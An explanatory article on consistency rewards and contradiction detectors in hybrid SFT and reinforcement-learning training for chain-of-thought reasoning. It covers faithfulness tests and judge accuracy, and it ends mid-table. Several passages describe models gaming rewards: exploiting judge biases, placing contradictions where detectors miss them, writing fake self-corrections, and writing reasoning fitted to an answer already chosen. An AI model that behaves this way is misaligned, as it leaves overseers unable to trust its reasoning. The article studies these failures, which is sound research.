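# Inconsistency-detection rewards in hybrid supervised and reinforcement-learning training for faithful reasoning

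## What an inconsistency reward is, and why a consistent chain need not be faithful

A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. This tends to raise accuracy on mathematics and logic, and it gives a reader something to check. But the chain may contradict itself, or lead to one answer while the model gives another, and accuracy scores don't measure either problem. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with an inconsistency reward, which is any part of the training score that falls when a detector (a judge model, a classifier or a logic solver) finds such a contradiction. They often train the model on example chains first, which makes the training a hybrid of supervised and reinforcement learning.

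Many of the papers call the result "faithful" reasoning, but the word has an older and stricter meaning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count an explanation as faithful only if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning-answer consistency is a different property, which requires only that the chain's conclusion match the model's answer. It is unclear whether a reward for consistency also produces faithfulness, or only chains that read better.

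### How training scores an answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For reasoning, each example contains a question, a reasoning chain and an answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the usual sequence as SFT on a small set of these examples, typically with chains from human experts, followed by reinforcement learning on a larger set of questions that come with answers but no chains.

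In the second stage, the model samples complete outputs, called rollouts, instead of copying example text. A program scores the rollouts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Outcome-only reinforcement learning scores just the final answer, and sometimes the format. It is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else.

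The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model was trained without SFT, using rewards for accuracy and format but no constraint on the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the successor model, R1, the company began with thousands of supervised examples and added a "language consistency reward". Despite its name, that reward measures only the share of words in the target language, not whether the reasoning contradicts itself.

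Both models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of G outputs (16 for R1-Zero). GRPO then converts each output's reward r into an advantage A, which measures how the output compares with its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

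Under outcome supervision, every token in an output's reasoning and answer receives the same advantage. Training makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the second rollout contradicts itself halfway through but reaches the right answer, its advantage is still +1, and training reinforces the contradictory sentence as much as a sound sentence in the first rollout. *AudioRSI* (2026), a training method for models that reason about sound, criticizes outcome rewards for, among other things, reinforcing lucky guesses in the same way.

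How often a right answer rests on bad reasoning depends on the task, and for mathematics the evidence conflicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models asked to pick the better of two responses frequently picked correctly but gave a flawed critique. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare, presumably because it is hard to reach a correct number by accident. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, found a much higher rate. Annotators who did not know which model wrote each solution read 100 solutions with correct answers from a GRPO-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled 32% of them spurious, meaning that the solutions contained unresolved errors or gave too little support for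 the answer.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the chains were judged, since "too little support" covers more chains than "invalid" does, and the judge on MATH-500 was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small size of the audited model may account for some of the rest. Logic problems look worse still. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), outcome-only GRPO raised answer accuracy on a hard test set from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the chains still contained invalid steps. The problem can also grow during training. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the share of chains that disagreed with their own answer rose from 6% to 19% between two checkpoints of one run.

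### What the extra reward changes

An inconsistency reward breaks the tie between the two correct rollouts. One way to build it is in *MOCC-R1* (2026), a system that writes counsellors' replies and runs GRPO after an SFT stage. Its final reward is the outcome reward multiplied by α + (1 − α)c, where c is a judge's consistency score between 0 and 1 and α is a constant between 0 and 1. A fully inconsistent output therefore keeps a fraction α of what it would have earned. With α = 0.5, and c = 0 for the contradictory rollout, the group of four looks like this:

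| Rollout | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Discounted reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Correct answer, contradictory reasoning | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

Training still reinforces the contradictory rollout, but only a fifth as strongly as the sound one. In this group, training would discourage it only if its reward fell below one third.

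Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Consider four correct rollouts, one of them contradictory. With outcome rewards alone, the model learns nothing from this group because all the rewards are equal. With any penalty for the contradiction, the advantages become +0.58 for each of the three consistent rollouts and −1.73 for the contradictory one, because the size of the penalty cancels out of the formula. So on easy questions a small inconsistency term can determine the whole update, and a false alarm from the detector harms training as much as a correct detection helps it.

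The effect also depends on whether the consistency term multiplies the correctness reward or is added to it. If it multiplies, a wrong answer earns nothing, however consistent its reasoning. If it is added, then in a group where all four answers are wrong and two chains are consistent, those two get +1, and training reinforces coherent arguments for false conclusions. That might be acceptable to someone who cares about readable errors, but probably not to someone who wants accuracy.

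Inconsistency rewards resemble process rewards, which score the individual steps of a chain. *VeriGate* (2026) defines a process reward model as a learned model that rates the next step, given the question and the steps so far. Such models have worked well for choosing among finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained with step-level supervision picked better solutions out of 500 than those trained with outcome supervision, at every amount of training data. Using a learned scorer as a training signal is riskier, because the model being trained can exploit the scorer's biases to raise its reward without gaining the quality that the reward should measure (reward gaming). For that reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. The same risk applies to most contradiction detectors, which are also learned models.

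An inconsistency reward measures only whether the parts of a model's output agree, whereas a process reward normally measures whether a step is right. The inconsistency detector therefore needs no reference answer, and *MOCC-R1* does not give its judge one. The underlying task is natural language inference (NLI), an old task in language processing that involves classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "The river is in India" entails "The river is in Asia", contradicts "The river is in Argentina" and leaves open whether the water is clean.

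### The kinds of contradiction

One step in a reasoning chain can contradict another. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal et al., 2023) gives an example from WinoBias, a set of short sentences with a pronoun to resolve. In the example, a cleaner got mad at a farmer because "she" brought lots of dirt. The chain first states that the farmer brought the dirt, then infers that "she" is the cleaner.

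Two contradictory statements about the same thing cannot both be true. Contradictions are therefore attractive as a training signal, because a detector can flag an error without access to the facts. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used this principle to find errors by asking a model for a second version of a sentence it had already written and comparing the two. In 63.1% of the contradictions they got from ChatGPT, both sentences were false, so removing a contradiction by keeping one of the sentences often leaves an error in place.

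A check that compares steps only in pairs will miss some contradictions, because three steps can be impossible together even when no two of them conflict (Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cleo, and Cleo is taller than Ann). A chain can also contain a contradiction and resolve it. A model that writes "x = 4", notices a slip and writes "no, x = 5" has made two incompatible statements but reasoned well, and a detector that ignores the correction would penalize it for checking its work. Son and colleagues use a separate label, "self-corrected", for chains that repair an error or abandon it before the end.

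A step can also contradict the premises. In another WinoBias item, the question mentions a guard and a writer, but the chain assumes that the guard is the only person mentioned. To catch this, the detector has to check the chain against the question.

An inconsistency reward can also compare the reasoning with the answer. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic model that judges whether a software agent's next action on a screen is right. During GRPO training, the critic sometimes gave reasons that supported the action and then labeled the action wrong. The remedy was a simple reward of 1 if the verdict implied by the reasons matches the stated verdict, and 0 otherwise.

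Early counts of self-contradiction included ordinary mistakes as well as these failures. Liu and colleagues (the 2023 study with the cleaner and the farmer) sorted chains into three types. In Type 1, every step is correct but the answer is wrong. In Type 2, at least one step is wrong but the answer is correct. Only Type 3 requires one step to contradict another. Type 1 resembles a contradiction between reasoning and answer, but most of the cases were chains that stopped before reaching a conclusion. Type 2 need not involve a contradiction. In one example, the model's reasoning is that "his" refers to a male person and therefore to the attendant. The reason is poor, but it leads to the answer the model gives.

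On the half of WinoBias where sentences follow social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 produced 196 "self-contradictory" chains. Liu and colleagues classed 80% of them as begging the question, or assuming the conclusion they set out to prove, and none as Type 3. A circular argument is consistent with its own conclusion, so an inconsistency reward would not have penalized most of these chains. Type 3 made up more than a tenth of the cases in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the study's rates reflect bad reasoning more than contradiction.

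### When each chain is fine and the pair is not

The last kind of contradiction shows up only across two versions of a question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X exceeds Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y exceeds X. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the two hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The chain that the paper prints for this second question does not mention the hemispheres and argues instead that "south of" means little between places on different continents.

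Each chain is consistent on its own, since its steps agree with each other, with the question as posed and with the answer. No detector that checks one rollout at a time can find the problem.

The full experiment covered 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten responses per question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions: accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across that family of questions, and the correct answer to the version it got wrong went against that lean. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the percentages are dated, but checks that examine one chain at a time still miss this kind of unfaithfulness.

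These inconsistencies may come from uneven memory rather than unfaithfulness. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and each chain could then be an honest account of what the model had to go on. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility and report two findings against it. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, and probes of the models' internal states before the reasoning began could partly predict which answer the model would favour. In about half of the pairs, however, only the cited facts differed (a different release date for the same film, for example). The selective pattern of errors in those pairs is suspicious, but recall seems hard to rule out. Arcuschin and colleagues claim only that stable behaviour across reversed questions is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

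Arcuschin and colleagues suggest rewarding rollouts that stay consistent when the question is reversed. GRPO makes this difficult. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reward for a correct answer plus a bonus for agreeing with the answers to other presentations of the same yes-or-no problem. All the rollouts in a GRPO group share one presentation and are compared with the same answers from the others, so the reward can take only two values, one for yes and one for no. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the bonus, leaving ordinary correctness training. Putting all sixteen samples of a problem into a single group preserved the bonus, but its effect on how stable the answers were across presentations was no larger than the difference between two random seeds.

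The term "self-consistency" often refers to something different, agreement between repeated samples of one unchanged question. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) sample eight solutions to a mathematics problem and count how many reach each final answer. They then train the model to prefer a solution with the most common answer over one with the least common. The method needs no reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, two rounds raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 41.17% to 63.91%. But the vote counts only final answers. If several chains share the winning answer, the method picks one at random, even though that chain may contradict itself.

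Comparing whole chains gets somewhat closer. Son and colleagues reward a correct rollout for resembling the others in its group, in meaning and in wording. In their audit, the spurious share was 18%, against 32% for plain GRPO and 27% for GRPO-CARE, which directly rewards coherence between reasoning and answer. The audit covers one small model and 100 problems, so the five-point difference between GRPO-CARE and plain GRPO could easily be noise. Resemblance is also a proxy, so if most rollouts share a mistake, the reward favours that mistake.

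### Fluent, consistent, correct, faithful

People confuse at least four properties of a reasoning chain. A chain is fluent if it reads well. It is consistent if its parts agree with one another, with the premises and with the answer. It is correct if what it states is true and the answer is right. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A reader can judge fluency and consistency from the text alone. Judging correctness requires outside knowledge or a reference answer, and judging faithfulness requires access to the model, to find out what it would have answered if the chain had been different.

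Consistency does not even guarantee good reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave models problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, one of which asks for every n such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single triple for n = 2, found that it failed, claimed to have carefully examined the constraints, and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but one failed triple does not rule out solutions for all n ≥ 2. The chain is still consistent because the conclusion does not contradict any earlier step.

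A chain can be consistent but unfaithful when the model already has the answer. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to 17 × 24, or been given it in the prompt, might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408". Each step is true and the steps lead to the answer, but the model did not use them to get it and would still output 408 if half the chain were missing. The supervised stage can introduce this kind of post-hoc reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) deals with training chains written by a language model that could see the target answer. A student model trained on such chains learns from justifications of a known answer, but at test time it has no answer to justify.

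Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments include the opposite case, an inconsistent chain that influenced the answer. The question says that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and it asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. The experimenters then changed one sentence of its chain so that it said 20% instead of the question's 24%, and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. (The paper describes this as the closest option available, though 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.) The answer changed when the reasoning changed, but an inconsistency reward would penalize this rollout because the chain contradicts the question and the answer doesn't match the calculated result. The same reward would give full marks to the rollout about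 17 × 24.

Two models can write the same chain and the same answer even though only one of them would change its answer if the chain were altered. Any detector that reads only the text must give both the same reward. Training can also remove an inconsistency between reasoning and answer in two ways. The model can learn to follow its reasoning, or it can learn to settle on an answer first and write reasoning to fit. Both earn the reward, but the second makes the chain less faithful than it was. Experiments are needed to determine which happens in practice.

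### How researchers test faithfulness

The general method is to alter the chain or the prompt and see whether the answer changes. The simplest version cuts the reasoning short. Lanham and colleagues truncated each chain after every sentence, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer given after the full chain. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On two sets of school science questions and one similar set, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model's answer was mostly determined before it wrote any reasoning. These figures come from a 175-billion-parameter model from 2023. The difference between tasks is the more durable finding, since it means that the same model's reasoning can be faithful on hard problems and post-hoc on easy ones.

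In a second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the chain to make it wrong, the tested model continues from there, and the experimenters check whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as truncation did. Two further tests check whether the chain helps in ways other than through its stated reasoning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots tests whether the extra computation alone helps, and it did not. Paraphrasing the chain tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss, and apparently it does not.

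In the third common test, the experimenter leaves the chain unedited and asks the question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that favours one option. If the hint changes the answer but the chain never mentions it, the chain has left out a cause of the answer. Models often do this, according to the studies that Arcuschin and colleagues review. Such a chain may still be fluent and consistent, because leaving out a cause doesn't introduce a contradiction.

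Passing any one of these tests rules out one way of being unfaithful and leaves others open. Failing one may not mean that the chain is unfaithful. In the truncation test, a model that gives the same answer with and without its chain is usually taken to be rationalising, but on a question that the model finds easy, the chain may accurately describe reasoning that the model could have done without writing it down. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unchanged answers were most common on questions where the model's prior belief was strong, while unfaithful chains were more common where it was weak.

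## How well contradictions in reasoning can be detected

An inconsistency reward passes its detector's mistakes on to the model being trained. Researchers have built four kinds of detector, which differ mainly in how much of the output they process at once.

### Four kinds of detector

Answer matching requires the least computation. A program extracts the conclusion from the reasoning chain and checks whether it equals the stated answer. If the chain has no conclusion in a fixed format, a language model can identify which answer the reasoning supports. In their 2023 study of self-contradiction, Liu and colleagues tried a version of this method in which they removed the conclusion from a chain, gave the rest back to the model with the question, and flagged the chain if the model answered differently. Answer matching cannot detect contradictions between steps if the chain still ends at the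 stated answer.

An NLI classifier compares only two sentences at a time, so checking a chain of n sentences for contradictions takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 105 for 15 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 65% of fully consistent 15-sentence chains. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* that pairwise checks also often miss contradictions involving more than two sentences, such as the three incompatible statements about the heights of Ann, Bea and Cleo.

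A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the reasoning chain and the answer together and follows written instructions about what to flag. It can in principle find any contradiction within a single output, but its accuracy depends heavily on which model is used.

A logic solver works on formulas, so another program or model first has to translate the text. The solver then determines whether all the formulas can be true together. If the translation is right, this settles the three-heights case exactly. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) uses a solver to track constraints over several turns of a conversation, and separately logs cases where extracting a constraint or parsing an answer fails. It also checks the answer, because constraints can be compatible with each other while the answer violates one. For example, "Monday or Tuesday"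 and "not Monday" don't conflict, but an answer of "Friday" violates the first.

Training systems have used several of these: R1-Reward relies on a judge model, CORA on a trained classifier and SPRING on a logic solver.

### From GPT-4 to a trained detector

Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look for self-contradictory reasoning in chains from two weaker models. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases found). Their best method asked GPT-4 about each type of fallacy separately and combined the replies with whether the final answer was correct. On GPT-3.5's chains for WinoBias sentences that go against stereotypes, this method reached an F1 of 52.2%, compared with 25.3% for a direct yes-or-no question and 20.8% for answer matching.

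Four computer science students averaged 66.7% on 150 items from the same set. That is low for sentences that people find easy, probably in part because the study defines self-contradiction broadly. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

Chen and colleagues trained a detector in the same two stages that many reasoning models go through. Its task was to find contradictions in ordinary documents, not in reasoning chains. They noticed that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, when asked to reason step by step, looked at different sentences on each run and so reached different verdicts. To get training data, they had DeepSeek-V3 plant contradictions in stories and articles by inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting sentences. For SFT they used 2,928 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, all of which had reached the right verdict. They then ran GRPO on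 2,000 other documents with a reward made of three parts:

R = R(format) + R(cover) + R(accuracy)

The format term is 1 or 0. The coverage term is the share of the document's sentences that the reasoning cites by number. On a clean document, the accuracy term is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. On a contradictory document, it is 1 + m/n if the model identifies m of the n conflicting sentences, 0 if it reports no contradiction, and −1 if it reports a contradiction but identifies none of the right sentences.

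The harder version of the test, on the ContraDoc benchmark, requires the model to identify the contradictory sentences as well as report that they exist. Accuracy rose from 38.5% for the untrained model with step-by-step prompting to 44.9% after SFT and 51.1% after reinforcement learning. The low baseline makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is, because the untrained model scored 48.1% without step-by-step reasoning. It did so mostly by answering "no" to nearly everything, and about half the documents contain no contradictions. F1 is a fairer measure here, and it rose from 16.2% without reasoning to 41.5% with it, then to 43.6% after SFT and 48.2% after reinforcement learning.

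The coverage term accounts for much of the last gain in F1, which was 45.0% without it. Adding the term raised the share of sentences cited from 25% to 85%, and the average output grew from 486 to 809 words. Chen and colleagues also report that "consistency" rose from 59.6% to 76.2%, but they mean agreement between repeated runs, not between reasoning and answer.

On the yes-or-no version, the trained model got 62.7% right. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 43% of documents that have no contradictions. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, got 69.6% right without special training, so detecting document-level contradictions was still hard for strong models in 2025.

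### Judge models on reasoning chains

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judge models on mathematical reasoning. Despite its name, the benchmark concerns step consistency, not faithfulness. It starts from 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judges were run on both the original and altered versions, which gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

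When OpenAI's o4-mini judged a single given step, it caught 92.0% of the altered steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the originals. When it searched a whole chain, it reported an error in 94.2% of the altered chains but also in 40.4% of the flawless ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly flagged 54.9% and 49.3% of the flawless chains. Annotators may have missed real errors in some of the chains they considered flawless, but probably not in half of them. Locating the error was harder still, and the best judge identified the right step in 68.0% of cases.

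Long reasoning chains seem to be a problem for other detectors too. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first extracts the essential steps and then combines four signals, including the coherence of the reasoning and its fit with the answer. In the paper's 2025 preprint, adding a consistency score for the unedited reasoning to an existing detector usually made it worse.

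A second test in *C2-Faith* deleted steps instead of altering them. The judges still scored chains about 3 out of 4 for completeness with 70% of the middle steps removed. During training, a model can avoid contradicting itself by stating less, and such a judge would barely penalize the gaps.

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a judge for transcripts of AI safety evaluations, where there is often no correct answer to check against. The judge works through an ordered list of questions covering six types of inconsistency, beginning with whether the reasoning addresses the task at all, whether it argues for incompatible conclusions, and whether the answer departs from its conclusion. Santano tested it on 60 transcripts, some unaltered and others edited by hand to introduce a particular flaw. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71. With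 the same prompt, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had a recall of only 0.39.

Recall varied widely between types of inconsistency, which the overall score does not show. It was 0.75 for answers that reverse the reasoning's conclusion, but 0 for reasoning that contradicts itself. There were only five transcripts of the second type, and the judge may have flagged some of them as inconsistent but given them the wrong label, which also counts as a miss. The judge passed all 15 consistent transcripts, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

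The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of unedited transcripts from three other models, depending on the model and the evaluation. Most flagged transcripts had missing or very thin reasoning rather than contradictions. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which exposes only a summary of its reasoning, so its full reasoning may have been more detailed than it looked.

### When contradictions are rare

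Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of inconsistent examples than ordinary training does. Suppose 10% of training rollouts are inconsistent, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the inconsistent rollouts and 90% of the consistent ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 inconsistent ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 consistent ones, so half of its 180 flags are wrong.

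o4-mini's measured rates on single steps almost match those in this example. The table uses the same 10% assumption for the judges in *C2-Faith* and the detector that Chen and colleagues trained.

| Detector and task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, one step | 92.0% | 10.4% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, one step | 82.7% | 11.4% | 45% |
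| DeepSeek-V3.1, one step | 94.7% | 29.6% | 26% |
| o4-mini, whole chain | 94.2% | 40.4% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, whole chain | 88.4% | 49.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, whole chain | 89.3% | 54.9% | 15% |
| Trained Llama 8B, whole document | 68.3% | 43% | 15% |

In an extreme case from the 2023 study, apparently only one of the 353 GPT-3.5 chains in one test set had two steps that contradicted each other. GPT-4's F1 for detecting that type of error was 3.1%, which implies that it found the one real contradiction and raised about 60 false alarms.

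The problem also gets worse as training makes inconsistencies rarer. If only 1% of rollouts are still inconsistent, 92% of the rollouts that a detector with 90% accuracy penalizes are consistent.

### Random errors and patterned errors

A reward can still work when the detector raises false alarms. If the detector's errors are random, a consistent rollout in the 90% example loses on average 0.1 of the penalty and an inconsistent one loses 0.9. Consistent rollouts therefore score higher on average, by the penalty times the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, or 0.8 of the penalty. Over thousands of rollouts, random errors mostly cancel out, so their main effect is to make training slower and noisier.

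GRPO amplifies the effect of the detector's false alarms, because on easy questions a single one can determine the whole update. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector has an 81% chance of flagging at least one rollout in a group of sixteen consistent ones.

Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Suppose the detector still wrongly flags 10% of consistent chains, but only chains containing the word "wait", which appears in a fifth of them. It then flags half of the consistent chains that contain "wait" and none of the others. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the reward now trains the model to stop writing "wait", and possibly to stop checking its work. If the detector's misses follow a pattern, the model can also learn to put its contradictions where the detector misses them.

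In *C2-Faith*, the altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught (a density of 0.139 against 0.235) and more procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute". A model trained against this judge might therefore learn to replace equations with vague prose, though Mittal and Arike did not train one to test this. They estimate that combining the three judges could catch over 98% of the altered steps, since the judges tend to miss different ones. But if a flag from any one judge were enough for a penalty, their false alarms would add up too.

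### Self-correction

Detectors differ in whether they can tell a contradiction that the model has repaired ("wait, that is wrong") from one left standing.

Resolved conflicts cause little trouble for answer matching, which checks only the conclusion, as long as the program extracts the last conclusion and not the first. A pairwise NLI classifier can't distinguish resolved conflicts from unresolved ones. Chen and colleagues, for example, planted some contradictions by finding two conflicting sentences, A and C, and a sentence B that resolved the conflict, then deleting B. A classifier that compares A with C gets the same input before and after the deletion, so it must return the same result for both versions.

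Programs that search for fixed patterns have a similar weakness. The parser described in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) checks the equations in a chain. It treats "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48" as containing a false equation and cannot tell assumptions such as "suppose x = 5" from claims. The paper did not measure how often these errors occur. A logic solver would also mishandle corrections if the translation kept both the withdrawn statement and its replacement.

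Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, counted phrases such as "can't be right" as signs of contradiction. These phrases were somewhat more common in wrong solutions to competition problems than in right solutions of similar length, so the count is informative. But after training with the paper's method, which rewards stretches of reasoning that move towards the correct answer, correct solutions contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that the model went on to resolve, compared with 0.47 after plain GRPO. Average accuracy was also slightly higher. A penalty on the phrases alone would have discouraged these repairs.

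Judge models can distinguish contradictions from self-correction if instructed to. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to count only unresolved contradictions and to exempt explicit self-correction. Santano's prompt separates exploring an idea from concluding it. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess which stage of its development a piece of text came from. It leaned towards pretraining, switched to evaluation, and then answered "pretraining". The scanner flagged only the mismatch between the revised conclusion and the answer.

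Rewards for individual steps also need a rule for errors that are later corrected. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a judge read ahead and mark a step as incorrect if a later step fixes it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step that fixes an error as correct. Using both rules would penalize the error and reward the correction.

There is little direct evidence on how often judges assess self-correction correctly. *C2-Faith* does not test this, because every original step in its solutions was already correct. Its false-alarm rates of 40% to 55% on whole chains therefore exclude the hardest cases, and the rates could well be higher on the long, meandering chains of current reasoning models. Santano's scanner passed all the consistent transcripts but recognized none of the five self-contradictory ones. This may show the opposite risk, that a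 judge instructed to accept exploration also accepts contradiction, but five cases are too few to tell.

Correction phrases also don't reliably show that a model has fixed an error. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that models re-examining a candidate answer mostly confirm it instead of correcting it. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and fake corrections, and reports that the last two become dominant in the later solutions within a chain. If a judge exempts anything that looks like self-correction, a model in training could earn the exemption by writing "wait, let me fix that" without fixing anything.

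## A supervised start, then a judge that compares reasoning with answer: R1-Reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a model to compare two responses to the same question, often about an image, and say which is better. Developers call this a reward model because its verdicts can serve as the reward when they train other models. R1-Reward started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that accepts images and text. It writes a comparison of the two responses, then outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better one. Human preferences determine which number is correct.

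### Correct verdicts from the wrong argument

When training rewarded only the format and the final answer, the model's reasoning often concluded that one response was better while its answer named the other. Because there are only two options, a correct answer that contradicts the reasoning means the reasoning favoured the worse response, and an outcome-only reward reinforces that reasoning anyway. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model can then learn that its reasoning and its answer are unrelated, and may eventually fill the reasoning with repetition or noise.

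Two-way choices probably make this problem worse than it is in mathematics, because a model picking at random chooses the right response half the time but can hardly guess the right number. The 2025 preprint does not report how often mismatches occurred before or after the remedy.

### The supervised start

Training began with an SFT stage, often called a cold start, before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues collected about 200,000 preference pairs from public datasets, roughly half of them from the human-annotated set MM-RLHF. They balanced the order of the responses in the pairs so that the model could not do well by favouring either position. GPT-4o then wrote a comparison and a verdict for each pair, with up to three attempts to match the human preference. They used the number of attempts to measure difficulty, and the reinforcement-learning stage included only pairs on which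 GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three.

This check on GPT-4o's chains covers only the verdict. A chain that argued for response 2 and then answered "1" would pass if 1 was correct, so the supervised examples may contain mismatches that the later reward penalizes. It is also unclear whether the examples included chains from pairs that GPT-4o never got right.

General multimodal models have no training in comparing responses, so starting with reinforcement learning gave poor and unstable results. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with a supervised stage, which teaches the output format and the basics of the task. A fixed structure also helps the detector, according to *CLARity* (2025), which trains models on multiple-choice questions. If the reasoning contains no clear judgement of the options, the detector can't reliably find inconsistencies, and the reward may push the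 model towards superficial reasoning. *CLARity* therefore first encourages the model to reason about each option, whether or not the answer is right, then introduces the consistency and answer rewards in a second stage.

The learning algorithm also caused instability. Zhang and colleagues first tried Reinforce++, which resembles GRPO but normalizes rewards across a whole batch of outputs rather than within the group for one question. If 255 outputs in a batch earn 1 and one earns 0, the one that earns 0 gets an advantage of about −16. Reinforce++ collapsed after about 150 steps and produced garbled text. Their modified version, StableReinforce, ignores any advantage beyond ±3 and limits extreme changes in token probabilities before they can produce numerical errors.

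### Multiplying instead of adding

To catch mismatches, Zhang and colleagues added a judge that reads the model's reasoning and final number and decides whether they agree. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the same model that they were training, in its original state. Its task is fairly easy, since it only has to compare a conclusion with a number, but they report no test of its accuracy. The full reward is:

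Reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The table shows the reward for outputs in the correct format, alongside a plain sum with the same weights (result + 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × format).

| Final answer | Does the reasoning match it? | R1-Reward | Plain sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
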